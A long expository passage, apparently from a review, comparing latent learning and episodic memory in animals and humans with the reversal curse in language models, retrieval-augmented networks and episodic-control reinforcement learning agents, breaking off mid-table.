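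Other critics thought the idea of a cognitive map was circular, because the map seemed to be whatever produced the flexible behaviour that was cited as evidence for it (Sharp, 2024, *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*). In 1946, Tolman reported that rats could take a shortcut when their usual path was blocked, but Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* reports that several later studies failed to replicate this. Tolman's idea received independent support when researchers discovered place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

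If the rats learned only a weak habit, a network could store the same thing in its weights through ordinary training. Even a map is not an episodic memory, because a rat that has explored for hours could merge all its walks into one map and keep no record of any single walk. The maze experiments therefore show that animals can benefit from experience that had no use at the time, but not that they do so by recalling episodes.

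### Damage to the hippocampus

If latent learning depends on the brain's store of episodes, damage to the hippocampus should abolish it. Kimble and Greene (1968) reported this result in *Absence of latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*. They compared normal rats with rats that had damage to either the hippocampus or the neocortex. Some rats in each group explored a maze, and the others explored an open field. All the rats then learned the maze for a water reward. Exploring the maze reduced later errors in the normal rats and in those with neocortical damage, but not in the rats with hippocampal damage, even though they had explored more than normal.

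In *Latent learning in rats with hippocampal lesions*, Means (1969) objected that the rats might have needed more than 20 minutes of exposure. Rats with hippocampal damage also tend to repeat responses, so they could have learned wrong turns while exploring and kept making them. Means used a simple T-shaped maze with one choice and made the rats visit both arms equally often before they had any reason to want food. This exposure cut the average number of free choices they needed to learn the correct arm from 5.83 to 3.33 in rats with hippocampal damage, and from 4.33 to 0.80 in rats with cortical damage.

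But the exposed rats had mostly just got used to the maze. On their first trial while hungry, only 5 of 11 chose the arm with food, which is no better than chance. The 11 included rats with an intact hippocampus, so the experiment could not show whether hippocampal damage prevents a rat from learning where food is.

Kimble and colleagues later found stronger evidence against Kimble and Greene's conclusion. *Further evidence for latent learning in hippocampal-lesioned rats* (1982) reports significant latent learning of a complex maze in rats with substantial damage to the hippocampus, although the rats still did badly in the maze overall. The damage was to the dorsolateral part, so the surviving tissue may have been enough for latent learning. Together, the two results rule out the claim that any serious damage to the hippocampus abolishes latent learning, but they leave open whether complete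 removal would. Even if it did, the cause might be a more general learning problem, because rats without a hippocampus also have trouble learning places they have a reason to find.

In *Latent Learning in Medial Temporal Amnesia*, Myers, McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues (2000) studied people with amnesia who had damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it. They used "latent learning" broadly, to mean that earlier exposure to a stimulus changes how quickly someone later learns about it. Exposure can change how much attention a person pays to the stimulus or how the brain represents it. The results suggested that the damage disrupts the change in representation but spares the change in attention. This could help explain why maze studies disagree, since animals with hippocampal damage might still show latent learning in a task that depends mainly on attention.

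Studies that test whether people can use what they have learned in a new way are closer to the problem with language models. Myers, Shohamy and colleagues predicted in *Dissociating hippocampal versus basal ganglia contributions to learning and transfer* (2003) that people with hippocampal damage would learn associations at normal speed and people with Parkinson's disease would learn them slowly. They expected the pattern to change on a transfer task, where people have to apply what they have learned. In a separate comparison of two kinds of amnesia, Myers describes initial data in which patients with damage around the hippocampus learned normally but transferred poorly, while patients with damage to the basal forebrain learned slowly but transferred well. These opposite patterns suggest that transfer is not simply the harder task, because both groups should then have found it harder.

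### Learning facts without remembering events

Peter Bayley and Larry Squire described an even closer parallel in 2002. Their patient, E.P., had lost almost all of the hippocampus and the surrounding areas on both sides of the brain. E.P. studied three-word sentences such as "venom caused fever" in 24 sessions over 12 weeks. He slowly improved at supplying the last word but did not seem to know that he had learned anything. When the researchers replaced the middle word with a synonym, as in "venom induced", he could no longer use what he had learned.

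E.P.'s rigidity resembles that of fine-tuned models that can repeat a fact only in the form they practised. But E.P. is a single patient and learned much less than healthy people do. A weak memory of any kind is more likely to fail when the cue changes, so the rigidity might have come partly from how little E.P. had learned.

People with developmental amnesia are a counterexample to any simple version of the argument. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They had great difficulty remembering the events of daily life, but attended ordinary schools and had language skills and factual knowledge in the low-average to average range. They had evidently still learned many facts in a usable form without normal episodic memory.

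One explanation is that the areas around the hippocampus were largely intact in the young people, unlike in E.P., and may be able to learn facts by themselves. The young people had also met most of their facts many times, in lessons, books and conversation, whereas E.P. studied fixed sentences. Models also seem to use facts more flexibly when those facts appear in varied training texts. These cases suggest that varied repetition can substitute for much of what episodic memory provides. However, the studies measured general knowledge, not whether someone could reverse a fact learned in one direction.

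### Why a brain might need two ways of learning

The theory of complementary learning systems began with a weakness of neural networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the ability to do the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic interference.

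A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts whether a bird can fly by adding up one weight for each of the bird's features. A robin has feathers, wings, a beak, two legs and a red breast. If all the weights start at zero, training on the robin until the prediction reaches 1 gives each of the five features a weight of 0.2. A penguin shares the first four features but has a black back instead of a red breast, so the network's prediction for it is 0.8. Training on the penguin alone until its prediction reaches 0 lowers the four shared weights to 0.04 and the weight for the black back to −0.16. The prediction for the robin is now

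4 × 0.04 + 0.2 = 0.36

The network has nearly forgotten that robins fly, although the training included no new information about robins. If training instead alternates between the two birds in small steps, which is called interleaving, both predictions end up correct. The shared weights settle at about 0.11, the weight for the red breast at 0.56 and the weight for the black back at −0.44.

Interleaving requires slow learning, and there is also a statistical reason to learn slowly. Brown (2023), in *Episodic Memory and Unrestricted Learning*, gives the formula for keeping a running average while throwing away the individual observations:

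new average = ((*t* − 1) × old average + new value) / *t*

where *t* is the number of observations so far. The result is the same as if the learner had stored every observation. But suppose an animal has visited a watering hole safely 99 times and meets a lion on the 100th visit. If a safe visit counts as 0 and a lion as 1, its estimate of the danger rises from 0 to only 0.01. That may be an accurate estimate of the risk, but an animal that remembers the particular encounter has a better chance of avoiding the next one.

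Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, use the lion to explain how the brain may handle both needs. The neocortex learns slowly and stores general knowledge in connections that many memories share. The hippocampus stores the encounter at once. One part of it, the dentate gyrus, gives each experience its own pattern of activity, so that memories of two similar visits to the watering hole stay distinct (pattern separation). Another part, CA3, strengthens the connections between the neurons active in that pattern. When the animal later sees the same watering hole, part of the pattern becomes active and the strengthened connections bring back the rest, including the lion (pattern completion). Signals from the hippocampus then reactivate the relevant parts of the neocortex, and the animal stays away.

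The neocortex can learn from the encounter later, as the hippocampus reactivates the memory many times, mixed with other memories or new experiences. This gives the neocortex the interleaved training that the small bird network needed. Machine learning researchers have copied this process, called replay, to train networks without catastrophic interference.

Most of the direct evidence for replay comes from rodents at rest or asleep. Place cells that fired one after another along a route fire again in the same order, about 20 times faster, during brief bursts of activity called sharp-wave ripples. The neocortex shows related activity at about the same time. Kumaran and colleagues also cite experiments in which disrupting these ripples impaired rats' long-term memory, which is evidence that replay contributes to learning.

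Some replay does more than repeat past experience. In the studies reviewed, it has joined pieces of different routes into a new shortcut and followed paths through places the animal had seen but never visited. This is perhaps the most suggestive link to latent learning, because the brain is working out routes the animal has never taken.

The original theory doesn't predict the reversal curse. It explains why learning new things quickly in a single network damages old knowledge, but a model can fail on reversals without having forgotten anything. Lampinen and colleagues add the claim that a record of the original experience also makes information more flexible. Brown's formula suggests why. An animal that keeps only the average danger can't later work out whether lions come mainly at dusk, because it has thrown away the times of its visits. Brown argues that detailed memories of particular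 events exist to let a learner keep improving its picture of the world, with no fixed limit on how complex that picture can become.

### The 2016 revision

In the original theory, the hippocampus mainly kept experiences apart and was poor at finding what they had in common. Kumaran and colleagues extended the theory after experiments suggested that the hippocampus supports some forms of generalisation. In a model called REMERGE, one recalled memory can serve as the cue for another. If someone has learned that A goes with B and, separately, that B goes with C, A brings back the first memory, and the B in that memory brings back the second.

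The search for a drug in the previous section lacked this kind of recall, in which one memory cues the next. A question about the embryo can cue the sentence that links the embryo to the gene IGFBP3, and that sentence can cue the one that links IGFBP3 to Mecasermin. A text store could do the same by searching again with each result, but each extra search adds a chance of following the wrong memory.

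The second revision concerns how quickly the neocortex learns. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats over several weeks to find six flavours of food, each at its own place in an arena. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Evidently the memories no longer depended on the hippocampus, although the original theory had predicted that this transfer would take much longer. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge.

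The revision weakens one argument for giving machines a separate memory. If slow learning is needed only for information that conflicts with existing knowledge or is unrelated to it, a network might safely store many new facts in its weights. Tse's rats were tested in the same way as they had learned, so their results don't show whether a network could use those facts to answer new kinds of question.

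### Do people suffer from the reversal curse?

People find some things harder to recall backwards. Berglund and colleagues gave the example of the alphabet, which most people recite much more easily from A to Z than from Z to A. In 1983 David Klahr and colleagues found that people took longer to name the letter before a given one than the letter after it. The timings suggested that people start from an earlier letter and run forwards until they reach the given one. A language model may do something similar when it reasons before answering a reverse question.

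Michael Kahana reported in 2002 that people who had studied pairs of words could recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Success at recalling a pair in one direction also strongly predicted success in the other. A table with separate forward and backward entries would not produce this pattern.

The contrast between the alphabet and the word pairs fits the proposal of Lampinen and colleagues quite well. People have recited the alphabet so often that it has become a habit that runs in one direction, while a recently studied pair depends more on the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that patients with hippocampal damage recall such pairs worse than healthy people, and that both groups do better with words that already go together, such as "dog" and "cat". But a long sequence differs from a single pair in difficulty, and a person studying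 a pair can rehearse it in both directions. Unrelated words also have no relation to invert. The experiments show that people don't have a general reversal curse, but they don't show that episodic memory is the reason.

### How a context window compares with human memory

The proposed design puts retrieved text into the model's context window, and researchers disagree about which kind of human memory the window resembles. Jacob Russin, Ellie Pavlick and Michael Frank (2025) compare in-context learning with working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. Both rely on temporary activity instead of lasting changes to connections. In their experiments, networks that could infer a rule from their input learned better when similar examples were grouped together, while learning in the weights worked better when the examples were interleaved. People show both patterns, depending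 on whether the task has a simple rule.

Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie (2025) instead compare the attention mechanism of a transformer with episodic memory. For each earlier token *i*, the network computes a key *k*ᵢ, used to find the token, and a value *v*ᵢ, which holds the information to return. The current token has a query *q*, and attention returns a weighted sum:

Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ), summed over all earlier tokens *j*

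Because keys and values are separate, a system can make its keys easy to tell apart and its values rich in detail. Gershman and colleagues think the brain may do this too. This separation may also explain why a model can reverse a fact in its input. A query about Aristotle can match the key for "Aristotle" in the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", and the value there can carry information about the preceding words.

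In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities in how people and language models judge the order of passages in a novel. They recruited 97 people who had finished Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* within the past month, showed them pairs of 50-word passages and asked which came first in the book. They asked two Llama 3.1 models the same question, with the whole novel in their input. People and models both did little better than chance when the passages were close together, and improved as the distance grew. The models reached at least 70% accuracy for passages far apart. The smaller model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's.

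The models did nearly as well when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which destroyed the plot. A single attention head, one of the units that carry out the calculation above, retrieved a signal for each passage's position in the text. People may also keep some record of when things happened, but nobody gave readers a shuffled novel, so the readers could have relied on the plot. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence of a similar mechanism. They do show that a model can have every word in its input and still fail to identify reliably what came first.

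On shorter material, models remember far more than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated the maximum of 20. The models also scored almost perfectly at repeating digits backwards and finding routes on a map they had studied. Telling them to imitate a person with limited memory usually made little difference.

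Wang and colleagues then limited the models to four short notes and removed the original material before asking questions. On most tasks this brought the models' scores closer to people's, in some cases much closer, but the models did not always forget the same things as people. A model limited to four notes has to select what to keep before it receives the question, and latent learning is difficult for the same reason. Storing the original texts allows the model to make that selection after it receives the question.

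A text store keeps the originals, which makes it more reliable than human memory in one way, but many of its entries would not count as episodic memories in people. Brown defines an episodic memory as a rich memory of a particular event, with many details bound together so that recalling one makes the others easier to recall. A document stating that Plato taught Aristotle is not tied to any such event, at least for the model. A record of an agent's attempt to repair a program is closer to an episodic memory, since it can include what the agent saw, what it tried and what happened.

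Human episodic memory can also mislead in ways that a text store might reproduce. Brown notes that people who have watched a house burn down tend to give a higher estimate of the risk of fire than people who read about it in a newspaper, even if both have the same statistical information. The vivid case outweighs the average in their estimate. A system that retrieves the few episodes most similar to a question could make the same mistake if its model relies on them more than on the general knowledge in its weights.

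## Experiments that hand a network the right memory

In the main experiments of *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data. They guaranteed successful retrieval for some of the networks by supplying a relevant text or episode from the training data with every question. The other networks had only their weights. Comparing the two groups shows how much a network can gain from a memory it doesn't have to find itself.

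Lampinen and colleagues first released the paper in 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026. The revision is slightly more cautious. In its abstract, they specify that the benchmarks are synthetic and propose that retrieval "might", rather than "can", complement learning in the weights.

### When a task is latent

The formal version of the claim extends the notation from the Plato example, in which a network trains on a text *x*, a task *t* and the correct response *f*(*x*, *t*), and learns a different task, *t*′, from other texts. Now add a second input, *x*′, for which the correct response to that task is the same:

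*f*(*x*′, *t*′) = *f*(*x*, *t*′)

If *t*′ is the question "Who taught Aristotle?" and *x* is the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", then *x*′ can be an empty input, because the answer is Plato with or without the sentence. In a maze, the task is to find a certain object, *x* is the maze's name and everything the agent has seen and done so far, and the response is the best next move. The best move from a given square doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so many different histories can serve as *x*′.

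In this notation, Lampinen and colleagues predict that a network will succeed at [*x*, *t*], [*x*′, *t*] and [*x*, *t*′] but fail at [*x*′, *t*′]. A memory that restores *x* turns this last case into [*x*, *t*′], where they predict success. Without that memory, they expect the network to fail even if it could predict from *x* that someone might ask *t*′, because training on the sequence with *t* never makes it produce the answer to *t*′.

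The claim covers only untrained tasks that are "sufficiently different" from the trained one. A network can get *t*′ right through simple association if *x* calls for the same response whatever the task, or if two tasks always have the same answer. It can also apply a task it has practised to new texts. Lampinen and colleagues, who call their formalisation a sketch, give no measure of how different the tasks must be, so anyone could explain away a success by calling the two tasks too similar. Critics saw a similar risk of circularity in Tolman's cognitive map. The benchmarks reduce this risk by fixing the latent tasks in advance.

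Language models do show latent learning in another sense of the term. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models improved at mathematics and at operating graphical interfaces while training without rewards. Once rewards began, they improved more than models rewarded throughout. The rewards were delayed, as in the rat experiments, but the result concerns general skill at a kind of task. It doesn't show that a model can use a particular fact in a task it never practised with that fact.

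### A codebook worked by hand

The clearest of the four benchmarks uses codebooks, each of which replaces input symbols with output symbols. Suppose that codebook 17 has four entries:

a → Q, b → M, c → X, d → R

The network trains on three kinds of document about this codebook. A definition gives the codebook's number, 17, and lists all four entries. An encoding document gives the number, a message and its code, such as "a b b a" and "Q M M Q". A combined document puts the definition in front of a message and its code. The entries for c and d appear in every definition, but no training message encoded with this codebook contains c or d.

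After training, the network can do everything except the last task in this table:

| Input | Correct output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17, with a request for the definition | a → Q, b → M, c → X, d → R | Correct |
| 17, message "b a b" | M Q M | Correct |
| 17, full definition, message "c d c" | X R X | Correct |
| 17, message "c d c" | X R X | Incorrect |

The loss explains this in much the same way as it explains the reversal curse. Training on the definitions makes X more likely after c in codebook 17's list. Training on the encoding documents makes Q and M more likely when a and b occur in a message that uses codebook 17. But c never occurs in such a message, so no term in the loss involves the probability of encoding it as X there. The network is trained to encode c in messages that use other codebooks, because all the codebooks share the same input symbols, but c usually has a different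 code in those codebooks.

The network could avoid the problem by writing out the definition before encoding the message, which would put the missing entry into its input, where it could look it up. But the test requires the code immediately. This workaround suits codebooks especially well because the number 17 is enough to bring up the definition. In a reversal, the question supplies the end of the stored sentence, so the network would need another way to find the beginning.

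The real benchmark has 4,096 codebooks. Each assigns the same 40 input symbols codes drawn from 128 output symbols, and provides 129 training documents: one definition, 64 encoding documents and 64 combined ones. The latent test uses messages made up entirely of entries that the network has never used for encoding under that codebook's number. Networks without retrieval scored close to zero, although they could recite the definitions and encode the same messages when given the definition.

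### Reversals, categories and mazes

The simple reversals benchmark has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, so that "dax are fiercer than fep" implies "fep are meeker than dax". The training data included all 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of the reversed ones, an average of 990 reversed facts per relation. The test covered the other 200. One training example in eight placed a fact next to its reverse, but the network still scored close to zero on the test. By contrast, in the experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues, practising a new format with half the subjects made facts about the other half accessible.

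The semantic structure benchmark is the enlarged nonsense hierarchy from the section on fine-tuning, described in 11,000 documents. Its questions cover rephrased facts, reversals, syllogisms and categories for which the documents give only the parent category. Guessing would score under 2%. One version of the benchmark has strong associative cues, and the other has much weaker ones.

For the last benchmark, Lampinen and colleagues built a simulated version of the rats' problem. Each maze is a grid of small rooms with 20 objects scattered through it. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and has to walk to a named object. In each maze, only 15 of the objects serve as goals during training. The latent test is to walk to one of the other five, which the agent often passed during training but never had as a goal.

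They trained some agents for this task by behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to imitate an expert's moves. The network learned to predict the next move on an optimal route to each goal in 100 mazes of 5 × 5 rooms, written out as text. Other agents learned from rewards, through reinforcement learning, in 3,072 mazes of 7 × 7 rooms, which they saw as images.

Some of the larger mazes came up far more often than others. The probability of the *k*-th most common maze was proportional to 1/*k*, so the most common appeared in about 12% of episodes and the rarest in one in 26,000. An agent can't have learned a rare maze's layout in its weights, so it has to learn it during the episode. Each episode also had five goals in a row in the same maze, so remembering what lay along the way to earlier goals helped the agent reach later ones.

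A learner might fail these tests because it ignored information it didn't need during training. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning agents to reconstruct everything they saw. They trained the other networks to predict all the text in their training sequences, including the parts that mattered only for the latent tasks.

### What retrieval added

For the networks with a memory, the researchers placed three to seven stored texts or episodes in the input before the question. At least one was relevant and the rest were random distractors, except in the imitation mazes, where all were relevant. The researchers used this procedure, called oracle retrieval, in both training and testing. The networks did not have to predict the retrieved text, so those with and without a memory received corrections on the same number of tokens.

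| Benchmark | Latent test with weights alone | Latent test with oracle retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Close to zero | Very good |
| Simple reversals | Close to zero | Very good |
| Semantic structure, strong cues | Fairly good | Only modestly better |
| Semantic structure, reduced cues | Lower | Also lower, but with a clearer advantage |
| Mazes, imitation | Poor | Significantly better, but far from perfect |
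| Mazes, reinforcement learning | Poor | Significantly better, but far from perfect |

Agents without a memory still found some of the latent objects, because they could come across them by exploring. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that retrieval helped less in the mazes than on the reversals because the agent has to turn a memory into a long series of moves rather than a single word. The reinforcement learning agents' memories may also have been harder to use. For technical reasons, the researchers gave the agents the internal states that the network had computed during the original episode, and the network's weights had changed since then.

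### Ruling out simpler explanations

A network with retrieval processes more text than one without. In the codebook experiments, its input could be 2,048 tokens long, compared with 256. The extra text might help regardless of what it contains, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a network without retrieval on correspondingly larger batches of documents. Unlike the retrieval network, this network also received corrections on the additional text, but it made no notable progress on the latent tests for codebooks or reversals.

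On the reversals benchmark, a network given only irrelevant documents, in both training and testing, failed the latent test and did slightly worse than usual on the forward facts. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that retrieved documents help because seeing each fact in more varied surroundings makes a network store it more robustly. If that were the reason, irrelevant documents should have helped too.

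The imitation-maze experiments varied the length of the training sequences from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then made the sequences longer or the batches bigger. Except with the shortest sequences, these changes did little for networks without retrieval, while retrieval gave large gains.

These controls are good evidence that the benefit comes from the relevant document, but they don't establish whether the document helps during training, at test time, or both. The successful networks had relevant documents in both phases, and having them during training might have changed what the networks stored in their weights. Testing a network without relevant documents after training it with them would show whether this change contributes to the benefit.

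### Practice at using context

Retrieval helped much less when the rest of the training data gave the network no practice at using its input. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the examples in which a fact and its reverse appeared together, but kept oracle retrieval in training and testing, accuracy on the held-out reversals was only about 12%. In the codebook benchmark, a network trained without such practice scored about 6% on the latent test. Reinforcement learning agents with only one goal per episode also failed to reach latent objects, although they did well on the trained ones.

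So a network can have the right document in its input and still answer wrongly. One possible reason is that during training it often didn't need to convert retrieved facts into another form. If a document gives the fact in the required form, the network only has to copy it, and if the fact is in its weights, it doesn't have to use the document. Training text that puts a fact next to its reverse gives the network direct practice at turning one into the other.

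Lampinen and colleagues think the same problem explains the small gains on the semantic structure benchmark, whose documents contain no clear examples of this kind. That is plausible, but adding some and checking whether retrieval then helps more would test it directly. The number of mazes also mattered, for reasons they couldn't explain. With 100 mazes instead of 3,072, reinforcement learning agents did badly on latent goals even with retrieval, although 100 mazes were enough for imitation.

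Pre-training gives working language models plenty of practice at using context, but fine-tuning can weaken that ability. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian. In some training runs, they put up to five solved examples in the input before each sentence and varied how they chose them. They ran similar experiments on writing database queries and on turning sentences into a formal representation of their meaning.

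Models trained with random examples gained almost nothing when the researchers later gave them an example very close to the sentence they had to translate. They used it less well than models fine-tuned with no examples in the input, which in turn used it less well than the original models. Models trained with the most similar examples made good use of a close example, but in most settings they translated less well when none was available.

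To see why, Malu and colleagues tracked three tendencies during training. They measured reliance on the weights by removing random examples from a model's input and checking whether its translation stayed the same. They measured use of the input by including a paraphrase of the test sentence with the correct translation and checking whether the model's answer followed it. For the third measure, they shuffled the translations among the examples so that the paraphrase had the wrong one. A model that uses its input according to similarity should still follow the translation paired with the paraphrase, while a model that copies indiscriminately may reproduce any of the others.

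With random examples, the models used their input steadily less as training went on. With similar examples, they learned less of the task in their weights and copied more. One model was asked to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report. It gave the translation of another sentence in its input, about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two sentences shared only the word "Iraq".

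Malu and colleagues got the best results across the whole range of similarity by mixing the methods. Half of the training inputs contained only random examples, a quarter contained the most similar ones, and a quarter contained one similar example among random ones. In a tenth of the all-random and all-similar inputs, they also replaced one example with a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, paired with the correct translation. They attribute part of the success to having related and unrelated examples in the same input, but their comparisons don't show this clearly. A simple mixture of all-random and all-similar inputs did just as well on sentences with low or medium similarity to the examples. It did worse only at high similarity, and the two methods were equivalent once the researchers removed the paraphrases from theirs.

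These results help to explain the experiments on latent learning. The network that received irrelevant documents was much like the models with random examples, since using its input did not help it. Oracle retrieval usually combines a relevant document with distractors, so the network benefits from telling them apart. But a close example in the translation experiments contains nearly the whole answer, whereas a retrieved fact in the reversals benchmark may need to be reversed. Training with a mixture of examples can teach a model when to use its input without teaching it how to convert the information.

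*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the second ability with prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from across the prompt gives another. About a third of the 17 models favoured the copied answer, and most of the rest favoured the answer reached by combining information. Training models on synthetic documents that define a set of endings and then contain questions about them shifted the models towards the second answer. The combined documents in the codebook benchmark also define something and then require its use.

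### What guaranteed retrieval leaves open

Some of the success with oracle retrieval was predictable from how the networks performed without it. They could already encode a message with unused entries when given the definition, and oracle retrieval is another way of giving them such information. The new finding is that a network can learn to pick out a useful document among several and apply it to a question in a separate document. The drop to 12% and 6% shows that this is a real skill, but it is a smaller advance than the improvement from close to zero to very good might suggest.

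Because the right memory is guaranteed, the experiments also don't show how much harder it would be to find in some tasks than in others. In the codebook benchmark, a search for the codebook's number would return documents about the right codebook, and a search for "fep" would find the sentence about dax and fep, along with other facts about fep. A syllogism may depend on a document that shares no words with the question. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately left this problem aside, noting that even people can't always recall what they need.

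In the imitation mazes, the researchers had to be more selective still. They chose episodes from the same maze in which the goal object had been either the target or in view, and they found that the episodes also had to begin at or near the agent's current position. For a latent goal, the agent therefore had a record of a walk that started close by and passed within sight of the object. It could do fairly well by following that route until the object came into view. An animal with a map of the maze could also use a walk that started elsewhere, by first working out how to join it. The need for nearby starting points suggests that the network couldn't do this reliably.

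For the 2026 version of the paper, Lampinen and colleagues tested less precise retrieval. With dataset size fixed, performance on the latent tests fell as the system retrieved more memories. A system that can't identify the memory it needs therefore can't make up for this just by retrieving many.

The networks were also small. The usual design for the text-based experiments had 12 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, which implies roughly 100 million weights. That is a tenth as many as the smallest model in the WikiProfile study. Training from scratch on artificial data gave the researchers full control over what each network had seen, but it also left the networks without the general knowledge that might let a large model connect a fact to a new question.

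Larger models also do better with facts in their input, though not always because of a latent learning failure. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports 80% accuracy on 100 facts when they were in the prompt, and 30% when the model had to rely on weight updates instead. The 30% figure was the same for the original questions and for rephrased ones, so the model had failed to store most of the facts in a form it could use even for a familiar question. That failure explains the gap without any special difficulty with new questions. In the same study, updating the weights on a set of passages made almost no difference to accuracy on questions that combine several facts when the passages were also in the input.

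Changes to training can also help a network recall a fact from a new cue. As a network reads "The capital of X is Y", the words before Y put it into a particular internal state. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), researchers kept the training sentences the same but shifted this state during fine-tuning towards the one that a different request, such as "Capital of X:", would produce. Afterwards, the models were better at recalling the facts when given a form of request that the researchers had not used to design the shift. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, even a random shift helped, and a targeted one raised accuracy by a further 27 percentage points.

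This result supports part of the theory behind latent learning, because it shows that a network ties a fact to the cue present when it learned the fact. But it also shows that researchers can loosen that tie without storing the original sentence. The method is more limited than retrieval, since these requests all give X and ask for Y, while reversing the fact would mean giving Y and asking for X.

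### Whether the memory has to be episodic

Much of what the networks retrieved, like a document about Plato and Aristotle, would not count as an episode in human memory. *Position* (2025), which argues for giving language-model agents an episodic memory, lists five properties of such a memory. It lasts a long time, allows explicit recall, forms after a single exposure, concerns one particular instance, and links what happened to its context, including when, where and why.

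A codebook definition has little of this. It isn't tied to a particular occasion, and its contents appear in 65 training documents, so the benchmark doesn't test learning from a single exposure. The sentence about dax and fep is no more episodic, and it also appears several times in the training data. In the imitation mazes, the stored episodes are demonstrations of optimal routes, not the agent's own attempts. Only the reinforcement learning agents received records of their own experience. That version is the closest to episodic memory in animals, but its results were much weaker than those for codebooks and reversals.

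The term is also used more loosely. Pink and colleagues note that researchers increasingly interpret the information in a model's input as a form of episodic memory. On that view, any document in the context window counts as episodic, so calling a retrieved document "episodic" adds no information. Lampinen and colleagues partly concede this, granting that at some level they are restating the usefulness of retrieval.

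The word is useful if it means that the store keeps the original experience and not just what the learner needed from it. In the earlier notation, the store keeps *x* instead of *f*(*x*, *t*). Suppose an agent passes a red sphere while walking to a blue pyramid. The note "blue pyramid: north, then east" is enough to repeat the trip but doesn't help the agent find the sphere. A full record of the walk covers both objects. Lampinen and colleagues make the related point that learning in the weights compresses experience in a way that favours the tasks and formats of training, while a stored episode is less biased towards them.

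This gives a way to test whether it matters that the memory is episodic. One group of agents could retrieve original episodes and another, equally reliably, notes written for the trained goals. The agents with notes should do about as well on the trained goals and much worse on the latent ones. However, agents given a complete map of the maze, with no record of any particular walk, might do as well as those with episodes on both kinds of goal. The advantage would then come from having complete information, regardless of when or how the agent acquired it.

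Keeping the original is useful mainly when nobody can predict what a later task will need. An agent that only ever has to find the same 15 objects could manage with a list of routes. Brown accepts that people often use rich memories of particular events when another form of memory would work better.

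## Reinforcement learning agents with episodic memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, such as moves in a game, and receives rewards that depend on what happens. It tries to learn which actions lead to the highest return, which is the total of all later rewards. Distant rewards usually count for less in this total than immediate ones.

Agents that store what they learn only in their weights learn slowly. One well-known design needed more than 200 hours of Atari play to match the scores a person can reach after two hours. Researchers first gave such agents an episodic memory mainly to speed up learning, rather than to make old experience useful for a new purpose.

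### Acting on similar past situations

Lengyel and Dayan proposed the idea of episodic control in 2007, as a possible role for the hippocampus in decisions. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned it into an agent that plays video games. For each action *a*, the agent keeps a list of the states *s* in which it took that action, along with the return that followed. At the end of an episode it compares each new return *R* with the stored value and keeps the higher one:

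*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← max{*Q*(*s*, *a*), *R*}

In a familiar state, the agent looks up the value of each action and usually takes the best one. In a new state, it finds the most similar stored states for each action and averages their values. One lucky episode can therefore change its behaviour at once, without gradient descent. However, a stored value can never fall. A risky action that earns a reward of 10 once and nothing on the next 99 attempts keeps a value of 10, so this way of updating values only suits environments with little randomness.

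On five Atari games, the episodic agent learned faster at first than agents that relied on their weights, though some of them later overtook it on two of the games. Atari suits episodic memory because 10–60% of the states the agent met were exact repeats of earlier ones. Blundell and colleagues therefore also tested it on three levels of a 3D game in which fewer than 0.1% of states were repeats. In one level, where the agent had to collect apples and avoid lemons, it took fewer than 3 million frames to perform as well as A3C, a leading weight-based agent of the time, did after more than 40 million steps. In a maze with one apple and three lemons, the episodic agent's average score rose above zero after 20 to 30 million frames, while A3C's never did. A3C eventually did better on the easiest level, which had only apples.

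### A weighted lookup

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, improved the design by training a network to represent the screen. States that look alike but differ in value, perhaps because of a few pixels, can then end up far apart in memory. The agent also gives closer neighbours more weight. If *h* represents the current state and *h*ᵢ a stored state with value *v*ᵢ, the estimate for an action is

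*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = *k*(*h*, *h*ᵢ) / Σ *k*(*h*, *h*ⱼ)

and the similarity *k* is

*k*(*h*, *h*ᵢ) = 1 / (‖*h* − *h*ᵢ‖² + 0.001)

The agent used 50 neighbours, but three are enough for an example:

| Neighbour | Squared distance | Similarity *k* | Weight | Stored value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
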